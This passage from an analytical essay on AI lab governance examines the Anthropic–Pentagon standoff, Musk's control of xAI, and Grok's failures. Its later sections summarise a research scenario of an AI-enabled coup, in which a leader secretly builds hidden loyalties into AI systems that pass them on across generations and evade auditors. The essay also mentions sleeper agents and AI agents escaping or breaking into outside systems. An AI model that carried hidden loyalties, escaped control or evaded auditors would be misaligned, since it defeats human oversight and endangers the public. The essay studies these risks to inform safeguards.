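On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, and gave them until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If they refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from sensitive military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs, to get Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

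At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Decoder reported that shortly before 5 p.m., Michael demanded to speak to Amodei personally and was told that Amodei was meeting with his leadership team and needed more time. At 5:14 p.m., Hegseth announced the designation, which no earlier administration had used against an American company. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defense.

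### The part the board and trust played

Amodei and Heck spoke for Anthropic throughout. In describing the negotiations, Judge Lin doesn't mention a board vote or any advice from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The directors may well have backed Amodei in private, but there is no public evidence that they made the decision or tried to change it.

The trust chooses directors and advises the company's leaders, so it could not give the order itself. Its appointees didn't become a majority of the board until April, seven weeks after the refusal. Its advice could have been useful, because one trustee, Richard Fontaine, had spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, according to Anthropic.

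Amodei also lacked the protection of the founders' special share, which Anthropic created only when it went public in November. He resisted the Pentagon without it, which counts against the idea that a leader needs 50.1% of the votes to resist pressure. The dispute had been going on for months, and even the ultimatum left three days for a board meeting, so lack of time doesn't explain the board's absence from the story.

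### Would investors have given in?

Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) described the dispute as endangering all of the more than $60 billion that Anthropic had raised from over 200 investors. Several investors pressed Amodei to calm the dispute. One person familiar with the talks called it "an ego and diplomacy problem", according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly declined to take Anthropic's side when the dispute came up in a meeting with Hegseth.

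That is some evidence that a board run by investors would have been more willing to compromise, but the investors were divided. Mathews (2026) spoke to six of them for *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*. One flatly disagreed with Amodei's position, and another thought he was being unrealistic about America's adversaries. Patrick Hable, who runs an investment firm, said Amodei had done the right thing even if it cost the company money.

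The lost contract was worth about 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. The designation threatened far more, and Anthropic later gave the courts evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. But Claude also became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store, and some investors told Reuters that Amodei could no longer back down without alienating a core group of employees and customers. The threat of staff leaving had forced OpenAI's board to take Altman back, and it now gave Amodei a reason to hold out.

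Amodei took a risk, since he couldn't have known how the public would react. But we can't infer from this what he would do if refusing cost Anthropic half its revenue and his employees wanted him to accept.

### How rival leaders answered

The Pentagon was pressing four leading labs to accept the term "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) explains that Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI were in the same Pentagon pilot program as Anthropic but weren't yet on classified systems. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon's many other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

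On February 26, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would push for the same limits on weapons and surveillance as Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). The next day, as Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed, he announced that OpenAI had reached a deal. OpenAI said it had kept both of Anthropic's red lines and added a third, against letting AI make high-stakes decisions (Deseret News, 2026).

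If OpenAI's description is right, the Pentagon gave Altman roughly what it had refused Amodei. But that same day Hegseth was insisting on unrestricted access for every lawful purpose. Perhaps he objected more to Amodei than to the limits, or perhaps OpenAI's limits were weaker than they sounded. Amodei took the second view in a leaked memo to employees, calling OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of his main rival.

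Altman is at least as strong a leader as Amodei, and had already survived an attempt by his own board to dismiss him. He still signed, so concentrated leadership doesn't by itself produce a refusal. Many of the people below him might have chosen differently. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

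Goldblatt attributes the difference between the two companies to their leaders' convictions. Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg attribute it to corporate structure in *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). They argue that OpenAI can present a military contract as income for its foundation's charitable work, whereas Anthropic has no charitable parent and must justify the contract by its mission of building AI safely. This plausibly describes the pressures on each company. But nobody has shown that a director or trustee at either one used their powers in February, and two companies are too few to separate the effect of structure from that of personality.

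### The government's case

Voters elected Trump, the Senate confirmed Hegseth, and Congress writes the laws that bind them both, but nobody outside Anthropic chose Amodei. If the military uses AI in a lawful way that Americans dislike, they can elect people who will forbid it, but they can't vote against a clause in a company's usage policy. As the armed forces come to depend on a few labs, those labs could use such clauses to settle questions of national defense that no elected official has decided. Anyone who worries about unchecked executives at AI labs should take this argument seriously, because it raises the same concern.

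Commanders also need to know that a tool will work when they need it. Michael testified in a written declaration that Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to request an exception to a red line. A general in the middle of an operation can't reasonably wait for a software executive to answer the phone. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

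These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and Amodei accepted that and repeatedly offered to help it switch. They are much weaker reasons to punish a company for declining to sell on the buyer's terms. The demand came from the executive branch, not from an act of Congress, and officials in that branch might someday misuse these tools. "Lawful" is also a low standard for a new technology, since a use may be legal only because lawmakers haven't thought about it yet.

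### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts. Judge Lin temporarily blocked one in March and struck it down on August 27, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it and had denied the company a fair chance to respond first. The law behind that designation concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage military systems, but Lin found that Anthropic couldn't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it, and could enforce its limits only through the contract. She also doubted that officials really feared sabotage, because Michael had emailed Amodei "we are very close here" the day after Hegseth signed the designation.

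The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on September 25. That case was decided under a 2018 law with a broader definition, covering the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product so that it fails to do its job. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority considered Anthropic's good intentions irrelevant under that law. The majority reasoned that even if Anthropic couldn't access models already in use, it shaped each new version through training, and the Pentagon couldn't keep using old ones forever. It also concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its opinions.

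Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deceptive sabotage, not a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government disliked. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. If she is right, the next leader to face such a demand will have more reason to give in than Amodei did.

On October 13 Anthropic asked all the court's active judges to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20. That day Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018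 in which it had reversed rulings for the executive branch. In the meantime the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work.

### A limit the next leader could drop

Anthropic's two limits survived because its leaders chose to keep them. During the talks, they had agreed to drop most of the other restrictions, and by Michael's account they were willing to consider exceptions to the last two. Amodei could still change his mind, and a successor could accept the Pentagon's terms without breaking any promise in the company's charter. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the charter defines the company's public benefit as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". A chief executive who wanted to supply autonomous weapons could claim that defending a democracy serves that purpose.

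If the charter prohibited the two uses, it would bind Amodei and his successor until the company amended it. An amendment would ordinarily need approval from the board and a shareholder vote. The founders can now carry that vote, so the prohibition would be stronger if dropping it also required the trust's consent. The prohibition would also help a leader negotiate, because officials gain little by threatening someone who has no authority to concede. But it wouldn't bind OpenAI, and the Pentagon could still take its business there.

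A statute could bind every lab and the Pentagon. It would also answer the government's strongest argument, since elected legislators would have set the limit. But Congress might never pass one, or could later repeal it. Amodei's decision is valuable as a temporary measure because a private refusal can protect people in the meantime.

### One person to pressure

A leader who decides alone is also an obvious target. The Information reported that Michael publicly called Amodei a "liar" with a "God-complex", and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic didn't help during the switch to other suppliers. Amodei kept the limits but apologized for his leaked memo, in what Semafor called an attempt to placate the White House. An executive who was more easily frightened, or had something to hide, might have conceded much more.

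Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a chief executive has a 10% chance of giving in to a threat, and each of five directors independently has a 30% chance. If a majority of the directors decides, the company gives in about 16% of the time. If worried investors had chosen the directors and each had a 60% chance of giving in, the company would give in about 68% of the time. The argument for a strong leader is right about boards like these, because the company would be more likely to resist if the executive decided alone.

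But a company can require both the executive and the board to agree before it gives up a limit. It would then give in less than 2% of the time with the first board and about 7% with the second. Even timid directors help if their consent is required in addition to the executive's, and they can't order the concession themselves or replace the executive with someone more compliant. A threat that frightens everyone at once would reduce the benefit, but the company would still be no more likely to give in than if the executive decided alone.

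None of this helps when the government doesn't need the company's consent, as with the June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Masnick (2026), Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had alerted officials to a way around the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) traces the crackdown to a phone call from Amazon's CEO, Andy Jassy. Amodei could turn down a contract in February, but the June controls were a legal order, and Anthropic complied.

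## Elon Musk's bid to control OpenAI and his control of xAI

Dario Amodei had no special voting power when he turned down the Pentagon. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has more voting power than the head of any other leading American lab. He first sought that kind of control in 2017 at OpenAI, where he was a co-founder and the largest funder, but his co-founders refused.

### The 2017 negotiations

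OpenAI's founders originally envisioned a board veto, and in November 2015 Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. By the summer of 2017 the founders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power, and they began negotiating over a for-profit company. OpenAI (2024) published many of the founders' emails. It chose which ones to release while fighting a lawsuit from Musk, but it included his side of the main exchanges.

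Musk wanted a majority of the shares. Altman testified in 2026 that Musk had first suggested 90%, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Musk also proposed a board on which he would appoint four directors and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly" as the board grew to 12 or 16 members. On a board of 16, he would have a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum.

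But under his plan, adding or removing a director would have required all but one of the directors to agree. Any two of Musk's four appointees could therefore have kept the board at seven, where he would have had a majority. His co-founders could also have blocked new directors, but a deadlock would have left him in control.

On September 20 Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he didn't want that control, but they doubted he would give it up as AGI came closer, partly because he insisted on being chief executive while saying he hated the job. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever and Brockman shared that fear, and thought it a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

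Musk had also told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They replied that the company would matter far more than any individual once it was on track to build AGI. This is a good objection to relying on informal checks, because they may be weakest when the technology is most powerful. Such checks still had force in November 2023, when the threat of a mass departure brought Altman back, but in that case they protected the chief executive.

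Sutskever and Brockman had financial interests of their own. They admitted in the same email that the prospect of making money within a few years had kept them from raising control sooner. Brockman's stake in OpenAI could now be worth more than $30 billion, and he would presumably own less of a company that was mostly Musk's. That is a reason for caution about his later testimony on Musk, but the flaw in the board plan is evident from Musk's own email.

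They had doubts about Altman too. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* recounts that they told him they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgment, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation. They also credited him with counterbalancing Musk, which they thought they did badly themselves.

Musk replied to their email nine minutes later, calling off the discussions and saying he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. He resigned as co-chair in February 2018, which left Altman without a co-founder of comparable standing to balance him. Their refusal kept one man from controlling OpenAI in 2017, but it didn't produce a board that could control the next leader, and Musk later started a rival.

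### Musk's account and the verdict

Musk told the jury in 2026 that everyone had agreed OpenAI would be a charity. He said he had accepted the idea of a for-profit arm only if it served the nonprofit, and that Altman and Brockman had later "looted" the charity. His lawyers quoted notes of a 2017 call in which he wanted OpenAI to remain an essentially philanthropic endeavor. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed a longer extract from those notes, in which he was discussing how to turn the nonprofit into some kind of company. He also said in the call that the nonprofit should continue in some form, which supports part of his account.

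According to OpenAI, Musk said in 2017 that he needed full control because he had suffered from not having it in the past. That is a reasonable argument for protecting a founder from investors, but a weaker one for controlling a technology that he expected to affect everyone. Altman testified that when the others asked what would happen to control if Musk died, Musk suggested that it might pass to his children. Altman was the defendant, but the question was still a good one, because a structure built around one person's judgment needs a succession plan.

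After the talks failed, Musk wanted to move the work to Tesla, his car company. Brockman testified that Musk planned to develop AGI there in secret because Tesla's shareholders wouldn't like it. If so, he meant to hide the project from the owners of the company paying for it, and not for security reasons.

The jury took less than two hours on May 18, 2026 to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports that jurors found he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, which put his 2024 lawsuit outside a three-year limit. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it that day and dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Musk said he would appeal. The jurors didn't rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original structure, as Goldman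 (2026) points out in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, so the verdict doesn't settle who was right in 2017.

### Who can remove Musk

Musk started xAI in March 2023, and it bought his social network, X, in March 2025. His rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026 and went public in June. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) puts his share of the votes at 82.3% after the listing, assuming the banks bought all the extra shares on offer. Most of those votes come from his 91.6% of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board.

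He will fully own a billion of those shares only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values and establishes a permanent colony on Mars with at least a million inhabitants. He can already vote them, and they carry about 16% of all votes, but he would have a large majority without them.

According to Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026), only the Class B shareholders can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, so he can't be removed without his own vote. SpaceX doesn't need a majority of independent directors, and its bylaws send some shareholder disputes to arbitration. Before the listing, the heads of three large public pension systems, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, objected in a letter to SpaceX that the arrangement was more restrictive than those at Meta, Alphabet or Snap.

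Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but controls about 60% of its votes, according to *Elon Musk's Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026), so he could vote out any directors who tried to dismiss him. SpaceX's directors, by contrast, have no power to dismiss Musk.

Nobody can overturn Musk at the company that now owns xAI, but he has described a more moderate arrangement. In 2024 he wrote that he wanted about 25% of the votes at Tesla before building AI there, enough to be influential "but not so much that I can't be overturned". He had called the same share his minimum at OpenAI in 2017.

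### What the speed produced

Brockman told the jury that Musk understood rockets and cars but not AI. This does not seem to have held xAI back much. The company brought the first part of Colossus, its data center in Memphis, online in 122 days, and the first part of Colossus II in 91. SpaceX compares this with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data center on an empty site. The comparison slightly favors xAI because Colossus reused an existing factory, but the gap is still very large. The two sites now provide about a gigawatt of computing power.

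xAI also released models quickly, with four major versions of its chatbot, Grok, between November 2023 and the spring of 2026. SpaceX says Grok reached the frontier on a difficult science test within two years of its first release, faster than other leading developers reported. Some of that speed was probably available to any latecomer with enough money, because latecomers can learn from what earlier labs published.

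SpaceX's AI business, which includes X, had an operating loss of nearly $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025. Anthropic, a competitor, may become its best customer. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent about 325,000 of SpaceX's chips for $1.25 billion a month, which over a year would be nearly five times the AI business's 2025 revenue. Either company can cancel with 90 days' notice after the first three months, which also gives Musk an informal check on Anthropic.

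It is harder to say how much of the speed came from Musk's freedom to decide alone. He could commit huge sums without persuading anyone, whereas a cautious board might have refused. But SpaceX attributes the speed to its construction methods, which a board wouldn't have changed. If directors had spent two weeks approving Colossus, it would have opened in 136 days instead of 122.

### Grok's failures

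Grok answers people publicly on X, so its mistakes spread fast. In February 2025 users found an instruction in its system prompt, the text it receives before a conversation, to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it.

On May 14 Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorization at about 3:15 that morning, bypassing the company's normal review. xAI corrected the prompt within about a day, started publishing Grok's prompts, and promised stricter review and round-the-clock monitoring.

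Less than two months later, on July 8, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI blamed a software update, live for 16 hours, whose old instructions led Grok to echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. The company deleted posts and apologized. A Turkish court ordered some of Grok's output blocked, and Poland said it would complain to the European Commission. Within a week, the Pentagon still awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, the same amount as Anthropic's.

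If xAI's explanations are right, Musk didn't order the changes in February and May, and may not have known about them. His control over the company evidently didn't give him control over who edited its main product. Getting a second person's approval would have taken minutes. xAI promised such reviews after May, but the July update still got through, so the reviewers either missed the danger or never saw the update. Hamilton hoped that a single executive would have nobody else to blame. Musk could blame employees and old code, and the public had no way to dismiss him whichever explanation it believed.

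The sexualized images were a different kind of failure, because Grok was doing what users asked. In late 2025 and early 2026, people on X could post a photograph of a real person and tell Grok to undress them. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that at least 23,000 of the resulting images were child sexual abuse material. Satter, Wang and Dastin reported for Reuters that one group of researchers put the total number of sexualized images at about 3 million. Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok, but that denial does not cover images that sexualize children without showing them naked.

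X first put responsibility on users. In early January, its safety account warned that X would treat anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content like someone who had uploaded it, according to the Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on January 5, gave it four days to respond and opened a formal investigation on January 12, as Mann (2026) reported in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*. X limited the image tools on Grok's account to paying subscribers. Later in January, xAI said it had blocked requests for sexualized images of real people.

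Musk could have temporarily switched off the image tool in an afternoon without asking anybody, and no one else at the company could have done it over his objection. He had all the discretion that the argument from crisis response requires, and the situation called for a stop, but even a partial one took weeks of public outrage. The company's later conduct doesn't suggest that it had simply been slow to notice. In March, Musk said that Grok's image generator would allow whatever an R-rated movie allows, according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's Spicy mode as a risk*. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found Grok still hosting sexualized deepfakes of famous women.

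Since shareholders and directors can't overrule Musk, the remaining structural checks are governments and courts, which have been slow. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, but Britain's online safety law doesn't let it investigate xAI, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026). Ofcom was still gathering evidence in October, nine months after opening the case, and Digital Policy Alert recorded that it had narrowed the inquiry. The European Commission's investigation was still open in December, when an EU ban on tools that digitally undress people took effect. Canada, Brazil and California also opened inquiries. In France, Musk ignored a legal summons in April.

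Financial losses may get Musk's attention sooner than regulators' rulings, since a country can block a chatbot in a day but a regulator needs months to prove a breach. SpaceX set aside more than $500 million for possible litigation losses, which OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026) connects with Grok's explicit images. The company also warned investors that it could lose access to some markets because of inquiries into such images, and acknowledged that this had already happened, according to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026).

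### Do labs with one owner do worse on safety?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for caution about AI, asks a panel of experts to grade labs on their safety practices. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. xAI and Meta, the two American labs with a single controlling owner, each got a D. The grades came out before the worst of the image scandal and before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

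This is weak evidence against one-person control. If control made no difference, the two labs with a controlling owner would have a one in ten chance of taking the bottom two of five places. Widening the sample doesn't strengthen the case much, because Alibaba, a Chinese technology company with no controlling owner, got a lower grade than xAI. Google DeepMind is also hard to classify, because Alphabet's two founders together hold most of the company's votes. Governance is one of the index's six categories, so the panel may have marked some labs down partly for how they are controlled.

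The people who run these labs also chose how they are governed. Musk left OpenAI after his co-founders refused him control, and later founded xAI, where nobody could refuse him. Several of the people who stayed at OpenAI, including Dario Amodei, later left to start Anthropic and gave a trust some power over its board. Leaders who worry about their own mistakes are more likely to accept oversight and to pay for safety testing. The labs with more oversight might therefore have been more careful than the others even without it.

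Their businesses differ too. Anthropic sells mainly to companies that will pay for a reliable product. xAI and Meta own social networks, where a provocative chatbot attracts attention, and Meta has given away the weights of many of its models, which makes some safeguards impossible to enforce. xAI is also the youngest of the five. A better test would be to follow one lab through a change of control. Anthropic's founders acquired their 50.1% only in November, so outsiders can watch whether its practices get worse, though many other things will change at the same time.

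Under cross-examination, Musk agreed that for-profit AI companies create a safety risk and that xAI is one of them. When asked whether he knew what a "safety card" was, he replied, "Why a card?" The lawyer presumably meant a system card, like the one Anthropic published for Mythos. The confusion was partly the lawyer's fault, but most heads of frontier labs would have guessed what the lawyer meant.

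### Would a frightened owner stop?

Some people think a single owner is safer in an extreme case. Musk and Zuckerberg don't want to die, so if either became convinced that his next model might kill everyone, he could cancel it the same day. In a large bureaucracy, everyone might share that fear without anyone being able to change course.

The usual answer is that individual control raises variance. Companies run by powerful founders had more variable results in the study by Adams and colleagues, and labs' attitudes to danger may vary more under individual control too. Some owners will be more cautious than a committee and others more reckless. Whether the public should want this variation depends on how the labs' choices combine.

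Suppose there are five labs, each with one owner, and each owner is equally likely to be cautious, moderate or reckless. The chance that at least one owner is reckless is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87%, and the chance that at least one is cautious is the same. If one reckless lab is enough to cause a catastrophe, five labs run by moderate committees would be much safer. But the greater variation among single owners would help if one cautious lab could protect everybody, for example by inventing a defense that the others would adopt.

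AI today seems closer to the first case, because a lab can advance the technology by itself but can't make its rivals pause. The argument for a single owner is stronger if one lab is far ahead, because its owner's decision to stop would then delay the technology significantly. It is also stronger if disaster is nearly certain on the present course, since a gamble would then improve the odds. Someone who thinks the present course is dangerous but probably survivable should want less variance.

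Musk is an obvious test case for the argument because he plainly fears catastrophe. He testified that the worst outcome would be "that AI kills everyone". In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he started xAI the same month. Josh Achiam, who still works at OpenAI, told the jury that when Musk announced his departure in 2018, he wanted to build AGI very fast because he feared what someone else would do with it. When Achiam objected that this was reckless, Musk called him a jackass. Brockman remembered Musk saying there was no point in the sheep worrying about safety if the wolves didn't. Both witnesses have large stakes in OpenAI, but what Musk has built since fits their account.

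An owner who fears AI can still race to build it if he fears his competitors more. Musk may well stop if he sees clear evidence that his own model is about to kill people, but a chief executive doesn't need 82% of the votes to do that. Altman halted work at OpenAI several times in 2026 under a board that could have dismissed him. Musk could give a safety committee the power to halt xAI's work and keep that power himself too.

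## A lab leader's seizure of power, step by step

Nobody can dismiss Elon Musk from the company that owns xAI, but he still depends on employees, suppliers and the government's tolerance. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organization Forethought, explains how advanced AI could free a leader from that dependence. It is the most detailed case for fearing an unchecked leader when AI becomes most powerful.

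### The scenario

Their fullest story is about a fictional character, Nathan Reeves. He runs a US government project, but they think a company's chief executive could take most of the same steps.

1. In 2030 the government puts the country's frontier AI development and computing power under one authority. It appoints Reeves to lead it, with very broad powers.
2. The project builds an AI that can improve itself. Reeves gradually replaces his human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him.
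3. As the project approaches superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), Reeves fears that Pentagon officials will turn it into a weapon. An AI adviser that only he can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him.
4. His AI workers build in that loyalty, and each generation passes it on to the next. Outside testers can't find it because the project is so far ahead of them.
5. The military deploys drones, tanks and communication networks that run on these systems.
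6. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

As late as the third step, Reeves could tell himself that he was protecting the world from the Pentagon. A leader might therefore take the first steps toward seizing power out of sincere concern for safety.

The story combines three risk factors. The first is an AI workforce that openly obeys a single leader. Today even dictators need soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders, but a leader could train AI workers never to refuse. The second is hidden loyalty, where a system appears to serve its owner but works for someone else. The third is exclusive access to decisive abilities, such as hacking, weapons design and political strategy. Each factor makes the others easier to achieve. For example, obedient AI workers can insert hidden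 loyalties without a human noticing, and a leader with the best AI can hide those loyalties from everyone else's AI.

### What the authors argue and what they assume

| Step | Their argument | What they assume |
|---|---|---|
| The leader replaces staff with obedient AI | Competition pushes labs to automate, and managers can reject ethical limits as unproductive | AI can do all of the researchers' work |
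| Hidden loyalties spread to later systems | Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them | Auditors can't detect the more advanced versions |
| The leader has much better AI than anyone else | Development costs are rising, and AI that improves AI could widen a lead | Rivals fall far behind and can't catch up |
| The military deploys the systems | Armies fear falling behind their enemies | Autonomous weapons replace enough soldiers to decide a coup |
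| The leader gives the order | Some people will seize power if they find it within easy reach | This leader is one of them |

The argument about hidden loyalties is less secure than the one about automation. Davidson and colleagues concede that, when they wrote, inserting such a loyalty took so much technical work that somebody would probably have noticed, and that detection will also improve. They expect a leader to succeed mainly because auditors will have weaker AI than the lab, or too little access to its models. The argument therefore depends heavily on one lab having a large lead. No lab had one in late 2026, when OpenAI's newest model was close to Anthropic's on general tests. Davidson and colleagues think the risk would still be serious with several equally capable companies, but significantly lower.

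They also describe how a company's chief executive could stage a coup without the military deploying anything. The company automates its own research, replaces all its employees and builds a huge base of factories and robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive has the robots secretly make thousands of tiny drones to attack key officials. The secrecy is the least convincing part, since a government worried enough to break up the company would presumably be watching its factories.

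The steps in a seizure of power aren't independent, and this makes the whole chain more likely. If five steps each had a 50% chance and were independent, all five would happen about 3% of the time. If one of them, a large lead over other labs, had a 50% chance and raised the chance of each of the other four to 80%, all five would happen about 20% of the time. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the comparison shows why preventing one lab from getting far ahead could reduce the risk so much.

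### Why danger might peak with the stakes

Supporters of executive discretion say that a leader needs the most freedom when the most is at stake. The scenario suggests an answer with four parts. As AI becomes more capable:

1. The prize for seizing power rises.
2. Errors become harder to reverse.
3. Informal checks weaken.
4. Leaders find their earlier promises more costly to keep.

If all four are true, a leader who is safe to trust today could become dangerous without any change of character. The four need separate tests because the evidence is much better for some than for others.

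### A bigger prize

Suppose a leader would gain *V* from a successful seizure of power and lose *C* from a failed one, and the chance of success is *p*. A purely selfish leader would try if *p* × *V* exceeded (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently if *p* exceeded *C* ÷ (*V* + *C*). That threshold is 50% when *V* equals *C* and falls to 10% when *V* is nine times *C*. *V* rises with the power of the technology, while *C* stays roughly constant because prison is about as bad for a plotter as it was before.

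Most people wouldn't attempt a coup however good the odds, and the head of a successful lab already has money and influence. The calculation applies only to the few who would consider it, and to leaders who persuade themselves that someone worse will take power if they don't. In 2017, Musk and his co-founders were already worried that a rival might create an "AGI dictatorship".

Supporters of discretion can fairly point out that higher stakes also make a good leader's quick decisions more valuable. But everyone benefits from a good decision about safety, whereas a leader who seizes power gains at everyone else's expense. The more a leader could gain by seizing power, the further a tempted leader's interests diverge from the public's. This part of the argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how many leaders would be tempted.

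### Mistakes that nobody can undo

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to figures that Davidson and colleagues cite. The new rulers still needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, any of whom could later turn against them. A ruler with AI soldiers and workers could ignore strikes and eventually discard even close allies. Davidson and colleagues think such a ruler might stay in power indefinitely.

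Most of a lab's mistakes are much easier to correct than a seizure of power. xAI repaired Grok's prompt in about a day, and OpenAI abandoned a training run after an agent got out. Mistakes don't automatically become permanent as AI becomes more capable, but they do when a model escapes, when a hidden loyalty spreads to the systems people would use to look for it, or when nobody outside the lab has AI good enough to resist.

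Waiting for permission can also cause irreversible harm if thieves copy a model in the meantime. The argument therefore supports checks on training, deploying and sharing powerful systems, but it doesn't support requiring a leader to get permission before shutting one down.

### What a staff walkout would still achieve

In November 2023 OpenAI's staff defeated its board by threatening to leave, which worked because the company was worth little without them. By June 2026 AI models were writing most of the code at major AI companies, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported on in October.

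Engineers still direct and review much of the code Claude writes, so the share of research that AI leads is a better measure. Anthropic estimated in a September post on the pace of AI development that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If it is roughly right, people still led about three-quarters of the work, and a mass walkout would stop most of the company's progress. If Claude's share rose by the same number of percentage points over another six months, it would reach about half.

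If staff walked out, a few loyal engineers could probably keep Anthropic's existing models running for a while, and a leader planning a coup might need only those models. Staff therefore still have a lot of power over what a lab builds next, but less over how a leader uses what it has already built.

It also takes only one employee to report a plot. If each person who knows about it has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 87% with 200 people, 18% with 20, and 5% with five. Limiting knowledge to a few people, as labs would to keep a software flaw from attackers, would protect a plot equally well.

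Until July 2026, Anthropic promised to share its unredacted Risk Reports, its regular assessments of how dangerous its models are, with all staff who have ordinary clearance. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires it to share them with only 200 employees, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew. That concern is reasonable, and 200 is still a lot of people, but the change shows how a legitimate need for secrecy can reduce the number of potential whistleblowers.

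Staff still speak out. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, so this was hardly a protest against management. They appealed to the government because competition discourages any single company from slowing down.

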